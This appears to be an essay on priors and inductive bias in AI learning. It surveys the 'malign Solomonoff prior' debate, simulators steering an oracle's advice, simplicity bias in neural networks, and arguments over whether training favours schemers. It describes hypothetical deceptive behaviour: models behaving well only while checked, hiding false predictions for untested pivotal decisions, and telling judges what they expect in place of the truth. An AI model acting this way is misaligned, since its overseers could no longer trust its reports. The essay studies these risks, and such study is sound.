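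She gives an example of the resulting odd reasoning. Someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, after which a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because nothing in physics depends on one camera. But "all pixels black" is a very simple event in terms of the AI's own data, so the hypothesis takes only a few more bits to specify than ordinary physics.

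Now let $K$ stand for the number of bits needed to describe something, given whatever comes before it in the sum. The direct hypothesis, that the camera is where it seems to be, has length

$$K(\text{our physics}) + K(\text{our starting state}) + K(\text{camera}).$$

The indirect hypothesis has length

$$K(\text{their physics}) + K(\text{their starting state}) + K(\text{output place}) + K(\text{target}),$$

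where the target is the particular stream of data that the simulators copied. Their technology adds nothing, because it develops when the program runs their physics forward. The two universes might even have the same physics, in which case the later terms decide the matter.

For example, suppose each universe takes 400 bits to describe, the camera 300, the output place 20 and the target 180. The direct hypothesis then takes 700 bits and the indirect one 600. A gap of 100 bits, which Kosoy also uses as an illustration, means odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1 in favor of the indirect one. Both hypotheses fit all the data so far, so more data of the same kind won't change the odds, and the AI is practically certain that it is in a simulation.

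The camera might take more bits to specify than the output place and target together, because the simulators choose an output place that is easy to describe and nobody chose the camera's location that way. The simulators can also ignore most possible targets. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on important decisions made with such a prior, the simulators save 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update.

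### Is it an attack or a correct inference?

Cole Wyeth, who worked on the grain of truth problem described earlier, used to reject Christiano's argument on the grounds that if good reasoning leads to the conclusion that the AI is in a simulation, perhaps its user should accept that conclusion too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains what was wrong with this objection. Solomonoff's prior does not assume that the observer is a predictor. Under that prior, the data might equally have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the fact that they come from a robot's sensors needs explaining. The simulation hypothesis explains it, because the simulators are interested only in decision-makers.

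We aren't surprised in this way, because we know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. The simulation is therefore an unendorsed hypothesis, meaning that a user with the same evidence would see much less reason to believe it. Kosoy told Filan that she regards this as two observers failing to agree when they see the same world from different vantage points.

### Reasoners with better priors

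In 2020 Christiano gave a more general argument, which doesn't need other universes. Picking programs at random is a poor way to form a prior, and an intelligent agent could improve on it just by thinking. It could, for instance, dismiss every program that fails to explain why anyone exists to ask the question. But a universal prior contains all computable predictors, including ones that reason with a better prior. Suppose such a reasoner takes $r$ bits to describe, and the probability it gives the observed data is $2^g$ times the best direct hypothesis's prior multiplied by the probability that hypothesis gives the data. If $g$ is greater than $r$, the reasoner has more posterior weight than the direct hypothesis, by a factor of $2^{g-r}$.

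Xu illustrates this with a deliberately clumsy programming language, identical to Python except that the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. A program of 1,000 letters then takes 10,000 characters. However, Python's "exec" command runs any text as a program, and that text needs no repetition, so the same program can be written in about 1,040 characters. The shortest version of nearly every program in the clumsy language is therefore ordinary Python run through "exec". If the clumsy language had a safety feature that Python lacks, these programs would all bypass it.

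Christiano sees two dangers in this. A reasoner that aims at good predictions may still generalise badly to the questions its user cares about, and one that has a different aim may predict well only while someone is checking. His preferred solution is to give the outer learner a prior so good that no reasoner inside it can do better. He thinks the same problem could arise in neural networks, though whether training favours such deceptive models is a separate question.

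Kosoy also thinks the problem extends well beyond Solomonoff's prior. In a review of Xu's account, she says the attack needs only three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the AI's own observations, and enough intelligence to estimate which kinds of universes and civilisations are common. The AI doesn't have to simulate the attackers, since it can reason about what they would probably do. If she is right, a very capable AI could be vulnerable even though nobody can run Solomonoff's prior.

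### Disputes about the numbers

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, expected to show that the prior wasn't malign and tried to estimate the lengths of the hypotheses. A person who lives for 80 years and receives $10^7$ bits a second takes in roughly $10^{16}$ bits. Earth contains about $10^{51}$ electrons, so a hypothesis that described the planet's present state particle by particle would be far longer than a plain list of everything the person ever saw. A hypothesis that describes the whole universe and then locates the observer in it is much shorter, because describing the universe may take only a few hundred bits.

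Most of the bits needed to specify a hypothesis go to locating the observer. Suppose it takes a million bits to single out one computer from all the similar ones in the universe. If only one of them ever uses Solomonoff's prior, simulators can identify it with a few hundred bits for our universe and a few more for "the computer that uses the prior", so their hypothesis is almost a million bits shorter than one that locates the computer directly. If all the similar computers use the prior, the simulators need those million bits too and lose this advantage. So the first person to use the prior for a momentous decision would be in the most danger.

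Steiner concluded, to his own surprise, that the prior is malign, but that this hardly matters for AI safety. Nobody can run the prior, and the approximations people do use don't simulate distant civilisations. It would also be very hard to work out what such a civilisation wanted without simulating it. Kosoy challenged this last point, replying that an AI could reason about simulators in general terms. They disagree about how much a very intelligent system could infer without simulating anything.

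Another critic doubts that the agents could control the program's output, because they can't see which part of their world it prints. In the critic's example, the program's instructions have 80 places where it might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That gives $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and nothing the agents observe can reduce it. Christiano replies that they don't need to know. They can write the same message in many places at once, and a small share of the programs containing their universe will read it. That share only has to be larger than the share of programs that read one particular camera, which nobody designed with any output rule in mind.

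The same critic proposes a harmless alternative, a program that makes the anthropic update itself and contains no agents who might turn hostile. The critic first guessed 96 bits for the hostile agents and 30 for the harmless program, then lowered the 96 to 81, which still leaves the harmless program 51 bits ahead. Christiano expects a large gap in favor of the hostile agents, because he thinks "data that matter to someone's decision" is harder to specify than some pattern that agents could produce. Both sides rely on intuition about programs nobody has written, and an error of a few dozen bits could reverse the critic's result.

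There might also be many groups of simulators whose efforts cancel out. Xu replies that since weight falls exponentially with length, one simple universe may dominate. Even if 100 civilisations had equal weight and different aims, each could choose at random to act 1% of the time, which would reduce its weight by less than seven bits.

### Can anyone simulate the use of an incomputable prior?

A more fundamental objection is that the agents couldn't predict the prior they would be able to influence. They live inside programs, so they can only compute what programs can. Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical substitute, but a practical method can't run programs long enough to simulate an entire universe. It would therefore give slow programs like theirs little or no weight, which would leave the agents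 with little or no influence over it.

Self-reference makes this worse. If the substitute did include the agents' universe, their simulation of the AI would have to contain a simulation of themselves, and so on. Each level would run more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the agents saw which of their actions the AI was reading, they could have taken that action long ago.

Defenders answer that the agents don't need an exact simulation. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can predict which arguments will win without building a copy of the government. Chess programs can play well even if they model later moves very crudely. The two sides eventually agreed that they differ on whether small errors in the agents' approximation stay small or grow as they pass through the levels of self-reference. Nobody has a formal model that settles this. The objection seems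 strong against the literal story, in which agents simulate the use of Solomonoff's prior, and much weaker against Christiano's 2020 argument, which only requires a reasoner to predict better than the learner that contains it.

Wyeth no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed, but lists the many conditions it requires. The simulators' universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without being built in. Life must also evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. The simulators must care a lot about influencing other universes, have a great deal of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators who are hard for them to reason about. Our own universe must be computable, and the AI must be able to work out what the simulators want.

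The simulators' hypothesis also weakens with time. Wyeth assumes that they intervene only at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. There are fewer than $2^k$ descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so such moments must eventually become rare, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against the simulation. This could still take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'."

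### What a bound on total error excludes

The limit on mistakes described in the second section seems to rule out lasting harm from Solomonoff's prior, at least if the data come from a computable source. Once the learner has enough data, a malign hypothesis can keep its influence only by predicting correctly.

One critic concludes that malignity depends on the environment as well as the prior. If the AI's predictions affect what happens next, the source of the data includes the AI itself. An AI that used Solomonoff's prior would be incomputable, so the source would be too, and the guarantee for computable sources would no longer apply. The critic expects the problem to disappear once researchers know how to handle learners that are part of the world they predict.

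Christiano disagreed, because some important decisions never produce feedback, and agents that could recognise those decisions would lie only about those. The critic accepted that feedback was central but suggested saying instead that the designers need training examples of every kind of decision that an agent in the prior could recognise as special. Christiano added that if the first mistake is catastrophic, the designers have to find those examples beforehand. The second section describes this difference between a disagreement that more data will resolve and one that the data never test.

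The same issue came up in a discussion of Wyeth's essay, where a reader defended a computable version of Solomonoff's method called cut-off induction. It considers only programs up to some length $N$ that finish within some time $T$, and gives them all equal weight. Simple predictors still get more total weight, because many of the longer programs are the same simple predictor with unused bits attached. The learner's total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor within these limits by at most about the length of that predictor.

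Suppose this limit is 1,000 bits and the predictor it refers to makes no errors. If the learner gives a probability of one in a million to what actually happens, the penalty is about 20 bits. The bound therefore allows about 50 such errors, even over billions of predictions. But it rules out a malign hypothesis that misleads the learner every day, because each false prediction that someone checks counts toward the limit.

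But the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, so a hostile agent can save its false prediction for the decision it cares about most. If the AI avoids an action because of a prediction, that prediction never counts against the agent, because it is never tested. The simulators could therefore predict disaster for every action except the one they want, much as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior predicts hell for any departure from a fixed policy.

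### Penalising slow programs

If malign hypotheses have to run whole universes, an obvious remedy is to penalise running time. Schmidhuber (2002) had already proposed such a penalty, the speed prior, for a different reason. Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't fit our intuitive idea of simplicity. Schmidhuber therefore based his measure on the fastest way of computing the data. *Learning Universal Predictors* lists the speed prior among the approximations researchers have developed because Solomonoff's method is incomputable.

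Xu describes the penalty as the logarithm of a program's running time, which is added to the program's length. Suppose a program needs $10^{60}$ steps to evolve a civilisation and produce its predictions, while a program that models the camera's surroundings needs $10^{12}$. The penalties are about 199 and 40 bits, and the 159-bit difference would more than cancel the simulators' 100-bit lead in the earlier example.

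But the penalty also applies to the direct hypothesis, which simulates our own universe from the beginning. A strict time limit would rule it out. The winning hypothesis would then have to be some kind of shortcut, and a shortcut can also be malign. Taylor (2017), in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, points out that a program needn't simulate aliens to take them into account. It can reason abstractly about how likely they are to be controlling the data, and a program that does this can be both short and fast.

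A commenter on Taylor's essay objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they wanted it to predict. The objection is fair if the aliens' message depends on details of their history, but less so if most civilisations would want the same thing. Xu also mentions Evan Hubinger's argument that a penalty on total time may favour programs with slow parts. A program that searches for a good predictor and then runs it may finish sooner if it accepts a slow predictor than if it keeps searching for a fast one. The slow predictor could use its extra computation for hostile planning.

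### Repairing the prior

Another approach is to remove the simulators' advantage. For example, the AI's designers could use very precise historical data to choose a universal machine. Simulators would then need a lot of computation to predict which version of the prior the AI has, so none of them could concentrate on the versions that favour their own universe. Xu notes that this assumes they can't simulate our history in detail with little computation and can't coordinate with each other.

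The designers could also give the AI a prior under which its data are probably going into a predictor. Taylor doubts that this would be enough. Aliens could build huge numbers of similar predictors, feed each one the same data as ours, and then add their own message. Most predictors that had seen those data would then receive the message, so ours should predict that it will too. If the AI could discount simulations, the aliens could use real planets as zoos instead.

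A real Earth has more influence over the universe than a zoo does, so the AI could give more weight to observers with more influence. But it would need to know which parts of the universe matter before it had learned anything. Aliens could exploit any mistake by giving their zoos control over a region that the AI wrongly considered important. Taylor is pessimistic about getting this right in advance.

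Kosoy's proposal is infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory from the third section that has trouble with negative values. Each hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, without bridge rules, and the agent searches that universe for places where its own source code is running. The agent expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. A hypothesis that states the laws of physics can then compete without the added complexity of describing a camera.

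This wouldn't eliminate malign hypotheses, but Kosoy expects it to remove their astronomical lead. She conjectures, but has not proved, that an AI and a user who both reasoned this way would come to agree. Christiano accepts that removing bridge rules takes away one advantage of the malign hypotheses, but doubts that this is enough. Safeguards in which the AI asks a human when its hypotheses disagree work only if the true hypothesis keeps a reasonable weight. If the malign hypotheses have 99.9999999% of the weight, the true one is about 30 bits behind, and even that gap may be too large for these safeguards to work.

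### An honest oracle without Solomonoff's prior

Simulators could have the same influence without Solomonoff's prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always answers honestly. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. Humanity asks the oracle which choice the President is more likely to approve of ten years later, going to war or conceding the territory.

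Any ordinary calculation would predict that humanity would win the war and the President would be glad of it. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle facing a pivotal question takes little compute, so most oracles in its position are probably simulations. Someone might well run such simulations to influence real oracles. The oracle estimates what typical simulators would want and concludes that their values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It expects them to show it a satisfied President if it recommends concession and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. It therefore predicts that concession will turn out better, and humanity gives up the territory.

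One of the two mistakes Matolcsi identifies is that the oracle's probabilities differ from those of the people it advises. A farmer in the surrendered territory could point out that nobody who only wanted to fool an oracle would simulate a farmer's life in detail. The oracle would answer that the farmer may not exist beyond the one sentence the oracle heard.

The other mistake is that humanity asked for a probability when it needed an expected value. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 oracles in this position are simulated, and that in the real world the President would approve of war with probability 90% and of concession with probability 10%. The oracle then gives war a 0.09% chance of approval and concession a 99.91% chance. But if the real decision matters a million times as much as a simulated one, the expected values are

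$$\begin{aligned}
\text{war:}\quad & 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900,\\
\text{concession:}\quad & 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 1 \approx 101.
\end{aligned}$$

War is clearly better by this measure, even though the oracle is still 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. This correction protects an agent only if the agent has the right values. A commenter on Taylor's essay pointed out that if an AI has to infer those values by predicting what a person would do, simulators could corrupt that prediction instead.

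In Matolcsi's version, simulators gain influence by running many copies. Counting copies doesn't work in an infinite universe, so the oracle must weight them somehow, and Solomonoff's prior is one option. With that prior, the simulators need only one copy in a place that is very easy to describe. Matolcsi regards the two arguments as otherwise the same.

Some readers objected that the oracle could never work out what its simulators wanted, since almost any aim is compatible with running simulations. Matolcsi answers that all possible simulators share at least one interest, which is for humanity to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators value and then pursues it.

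Another reader argued that anyone could exploit an agent that took such reasoning seriously, just by claiming to be its simulator and making threats, so developers would train this behaviour out of commercial systems long before those systems became superintelligent. Matolcsi agrees that ordinary training won't produce an oracle like the one in the story, and expects more mundane problems to make honest oracles hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

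## What prior does a neural network have, and which hypotheses does it favour?

Solomonoff's prior is an idealisation that no one can run. The AI systems people use are neural networks, and their designers never write down a prior. A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable parameters, or weights. Engineers set the weights at random and then train the network, usually with a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small batch of examples, calculates which small changes to the weights would most reduce the error on those examples, and makes those changes.

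The random starting point nevertheless gives the network a prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, define the prior probability of a function $f$ as the chance that a network $N$ with randomly drawn weights $\theta$ computes it:

$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim \text{initialisation}}\left[\,N_\theta = f\,\right].$$

Different settings of the weights can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. The architecture (how the parts of the network connect) and the distribution of the initial weights therefore fix the prior $P(f)$, the probability that the network computes the function $f$ before it sees any data. The optimiser (the rule for changing the weights), the size of its steps and the order of the examples can also affect which function the network computes after training. A network's inductive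 bias includes both the prior and these effects of training.

### What a network can express and what training reaches

A large network's hypothesis class excludes very little. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to do well on their training examples and badly on a second set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD on the same problem found a network that scored 98.5%, although the bad networks were close to it in the space of possible weights. Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that an inability to represent anything worse therefore can't explain why networks generalise well.

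Training can also fail to reach a good function. A parity function looks at $k$ particular bits of the input and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. On random inputs, someone who knows all but one of those bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. A network that has picked out most of the right bits therefore does no better than one that has picked out none, so SGD has little to guide it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that, for a basic type of network, the difficulty grows exponentially with $k$. The learner in the first section that never got past "always dark" had a similar problem. Parity takes only one line of code, so a function with a very short program isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn.

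### The evidence for a bias towards simple functions

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew network weights at random and recorded which functions they produced. A function's probability fell exponentially as its complexity rose. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) examined whether training preserves this preference for simple functions. For a range of standard networks and datasets, it measured how often SGD arrived at a given function and compared this with the function's Bayesian posterior, which is its share of the randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. The two correlated closely, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of a network's inductive bias.

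This left open whether the simplicity bias was the reason networks generalise, because researchers had no good way to weaken the bias and test the effect. Mingard and colleagues found that they could weaken it in networks of tanh units by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They used small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which gives 128 possible input combinations and $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They measured each function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs compressed, and estimated the prior from 100 million random draws of the weights.

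They then trained the networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and picking one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with the strong bias did much better than those with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions dominate unless the prior falls very steeply. If each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for the strongly biased networks. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$,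 the total for each level grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded all functions above a complexity limit. Once this limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further hardly affected the strongly biased network, whereas the uniform learner's error grew in proportion to the limit. The network's prior had the same effect as a small hypothesis class in the bound in the first section.

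Multiplying the measured prior by the chance that functions of each complexity would fit the training data predicted the complexity of the functions SGD found well. On two standard image datasets, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution also led to worse generalisation, though the function space was too large to repeat the calculation. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why networks generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in systems like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

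### How much of the initial prior survives training

Research from 2026 gives the optimiser a larger role than the earlier comparison with Bayesian sampling did. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile two experiments with opposite conclusions. In the first, which used at most 32 training examples, random networks that fit the data generalised worse than trained ones. In the second, which used much more data, the random networks usually did about as well or better.

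Drawing random weights until a network fits its training data takes far too long with more than a few dozen examples. Pakman and colleagues instead used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, using small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, a typical network that fitted all 30 recognised 28.5% of new digits, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed between 30 and 600 examples in all six combinations of dataset and architecture, but never closed.

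Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether a trained network still depends on the distribution of its initial weights. They trained image classifiers with 25 scales of initial weights. With plain SGD and small steps, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 made almost no difference. With Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points. With a well-tuned version of SGD, the spread disappeared and accuracy rose to 94.2%.

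Mingard and colleagues trained their image classifiers with plain SGD and equally small steps, so the harm they found from wide initial weights might not occur under well-tuned training. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the initial weights, and a network could still favour simple functions after training has removed the effect of that scale. But their results do show that $P(f)$ at initialisation is an unreliable guide to the effective prior of a finished system, which depends on the whole training procedure.

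Ordinary tests can miss such differences. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two sets of networks that had learned the same arithmetic task. One set was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the other came from sampling the kinds of solution that take up the most volume in weight space. After both sets had memorised additional noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original task right, while the AdamW networks had dropped to about 75%.

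### How simplicity trades off against accuracy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, describes how a Bayesian learner weighs a simple solution against an accurate one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to alignment. Let $L$ be a solution's average loss per example, which is the penalty from the first section with a natural logarithm, $\ln(1/p)$. After $n$ examples, the posterior weight of the solution and its neighbourhood is roughly proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

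$$F \approx nL + k \ln n.$$

The solution with the lowest free energy, $F$, has the highest posterior probability. The learning coefficient, $k$, measures a solution's complexity, and is low when the network's weights can change a lot without affecting the loss much.

The second term appears because a solution is a region of weights, not a single point. After $n$ examples, the data can't rule out nearby weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than about $1/n$. The volume of these weights shrinks roughly as $n^{-k}$, which adds $k \ln n$ to the free energy.

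Suppose one solution is simpler than another, with $k$ lower by 5, but its loss is higher by 0.001. At 10,000 examples, the extra loss adds 10 to its free energy, while the lower $k$ subtracts $5 \ln 10{,}000$, or about 46. The simpler solution's free energy is therefore lower by about 36, or 52 bits. At 100,000 examples, the extra loss adds 100 and the lower $k$ subtracts only about 58, so the more accurate solution's free energy is lower by about 42, or 61 bits. The two solutions have equal free energy at around 54,500 examples.

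If the losses are equal, the simpler solution is always favoured, by odds of about $n^5$ to 1, which is $10^{20}$ at 10,000 examples and $10^{25}$ at 100,000. The odds grow because they compare two regions of weights, and the region around the complex solution shrinks faster as data accumulate. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the odds between two individual hypotheses don't change if both predict the evidence equally well.

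The formula holds for Bayesian learners with a lot of data, but SGD is not Bayesian. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues nevertheless cite an experiment in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, followed a similar pattern. SGD first approached a general solution with a low estimated $k$, and later moved to one with a higher $k$ that memorised the training tasks. The formula predicts this order if training for longer has the same effect as adding data. That assumption is plausible but not yet well established.

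Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a similar trade-off. They add the bits needed to describe a hypothesis to the bits needed to describe the training labels given that hypothesis. A learner that minimises the total switches to a more complex hypothesis once that hypothesis saves more bits on the labels than it adds in length.

In the experiments, networks had to classify a handwritten digit as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was a clue that would work reliably on any data. Its colour was a simpler clue, but it matched the answer only because of how the training data had been put together. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In other runs, each image also carried a small watermark, which was an excellent clue in the training data, but only for a network that had memorised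 many different patterns. These networks relied on shape at first, then mostly on the watermarks once they had enough data. Across all the set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

More data can remove a bad shortcut, but it can also draw a network away from a rule that would have worked everywhere. A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to a function that fits the data badly. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses networks that keep training under constant random noise, with little or nothing to limit the size of their weights. In the extreme case, they drift towards a function that returns zero for every input, even if other functions have much lower loss. Practical training normally stops long before that point.

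### What simplicity favours in alignment

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes that researchers who explain generalisation by a bias towards simplicity assume that simpler functions are better. That is reasonable for recognising digits, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues doubt that it holds for human values, which involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. A rough heuristic that gives the right behaviour on most training examples could be much simpler than the values. Until there is enough data, the heuristic can have lower free energy than the intended behaviour, even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss.

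Christiano described a harder case in a 2020 essay on what he called inaccessible information. To predict what Alice will say, a network might build a detailed model of what she is thinking. We can check its predictions against what she says, but we can't check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. The network would then be using information that we can't easily train it to report.

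Suppose we train a network to report what it knows by rewarding answers that human judges consider correct. The hypotheses "report what you know" and "say what a human would say" both fit this training, and they agree on every question that the judges get right. Christiano worried that the second might be simpler. The first requires translating the network's internal concepts into human language, and some of those concepts may have no human equivalent. A network that already predicts people well needs little more to predict its judges.

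Where the judges make mistakes, the training data favour predicting the judges over honest reporting. Suppose the judges mislabel one answer in 1,000, and each hypothesis gives 99% probability to the label it expects. Honest reporting then has an extra loss of about 4.6 on each mislabelled answer, or 0.0046 per example. Even if honest reporting has a learning coefficient lower by 5, the two hypotheses become equally probable at about 10,000 examples, and predicting the judges is more probable after that. If no answers are mislabelled, the losses are equal and the hypothesis with the lower coefficient is more probable. Better labels therefore help only if honest reporting has the lower coefficient, or if the designers can also change the prior, for instance by having the AI learn it from people.

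### Are deceptive models more numerous?

The most disputed claim about networks' priors concerns schemers, which are models that behave well in training because doing so serves an aim of their own. Hubinger, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in a 2023 report, have argued that training may favour schemers because so many kinds are possible. A model that behaves well because it has the right goal needs a fairly specific one, but almost any long-term goal can give a schemer a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of this counting argument more convincing. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. A related argument is that a simplicity bias would favour schemers because their goals can be almost anything, including something very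 simple.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks can't generalise. They point to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong, yet the network generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments go wrong by treating every possibility as equally likely.

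*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox. "A random goal", like "a random chord" of a circle, has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it. The chance that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

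Hubinger answers that he counts something closer to programs, rather than counting functions equally. Short programs then get more total weight, as in cut-off induction from the previous section, because each has many copies that differ only in unused bits. Counting this way amounts to using a simplicity prior, so the counting and simplicity arguments are much the same.

This version gives the right answer for the addition example. A network that memorises the 992 sums and answers arbitrarily elsewhere has to store about 14.3 bits per sum, or about 14,200 bits in total. The arbitrary answers don't lower the total weight of such networks, because each extra bit needed to specify them halves the weight of any one network but doubles the number of networks. Memorisers as a group therefore have a weight of about $2^{-14{,}200}$. A program that can add is far shorter, so it has far more weight.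 Generalisation is favoured in this way as long as the pattern takes fewer bits to describe than the training answers do. This fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that even strongly biased networks did badly on very complex targets.

The need to store the training answers rules out memorisers but not schemers, which answer correctly because they understand the task and have a reason to do well. Suppose that turning a capable model into a schemer takes $s$ bits, and specifying one particular goal for it takes another $g$. There are $2^g$ such goals, and a schemer with any one of them has a weight of $2^{-(s+g)}$, so schemers as a group have a weight of $2^{-s}$. If giving the same model the right goal takes $h$ bits, the aligned model has a weight of $2^{-h}$. With $s$ = 20 and $h$ = 40, schemers are favoured by about a million to one, and swapping the two numbers favours the aligned model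 by the same margin.

Nobody has measured either number. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that $s$ may be small for a very capable AI, because anyone worried about such an AI already assumes it can plan ahead and deceive. The commenter also notes that deception takes extra computation, since a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story. This would count against schemers if training favours fast computations, as the speed prior does.

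Belrose and Pope give other reasons to expect a large $s$. Networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. They also doubt the assumption behind the sum over $2^g$ goals, that a network has a separate slot into which any goal would fit. They think a goal is usually just a convenient description of a model's behaviour, and that a network that kept its goal separate from its other abilities would usually perform worse than one trained as a whole.

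As for $h$, Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining (the initial training on large, varied datasets) shortens the description of some complex hypotheses. A model that has learned from a lot of human writing may already represent what people want, so giving it the right goal may take only a few more bits. But it may represent many other goals in just as few bits.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems too confident. Their objection refutes a count that gives every function equal weight, but it doesn't refute the weighted version, and their evidence that networks' actual biases count against scheming is suggestive at best. The weighted argument doesn't make scheming likely either. The May 2026 essay draws a comparison with biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent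 as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. Whether training favours honesty in the same way depends on the details of the process, which a count of possible goals leaves out.

AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists many of these details as open problems. Researchers don't know which optimisers and architectures most favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, or how much a model's behaviour in new situations depends on its random initial weights. They also don't know whether the noise from small batches is essential to SGD or just a side effect of saving computation. Other open problems are how likely language models are to become deceptive, and whether measuring the learning coefficient during training could predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. Researchers have already seen failures they didn't predict, including emergent misalignment, in which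 training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. According to AISI, most current explanations of how language models fail outside their training data are stories that researchers came up with afterwards. Its open problems include finding the simplest artificial task in which such a failure is the most probable result.

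## Has training been seen to settle on hypotheses its designers reject?

Researchers can train a network on data that fit two hypotheses and see which one it learns. In several experiments, it has learned the one they didn't want. No one can yet calculate which hypothesis a network will favour on a new task.

### Equal in testing, different in use

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for this problem in a range of practical systems. In one test, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Each copy recognised about 76% of new photographs, with a standard deviation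 of 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the clean photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

They found the same thing in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in some of their random initial weights. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training set but behaved quite differently on a fifth type, though that test used only 287 images. A clinic could not have reliably told from their ordinary test scores which of the two would work better with the fifth camera.

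In these cases several hypotheses fit the training data equally well, and the random seed helps determine which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the wrong hypothesis fits the data best. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgements, which may have drawn on information outside the picture, so the most accurate predictor on the training data had to use them, and trying more seeds can't fix that.

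### The agent that ran past the coin

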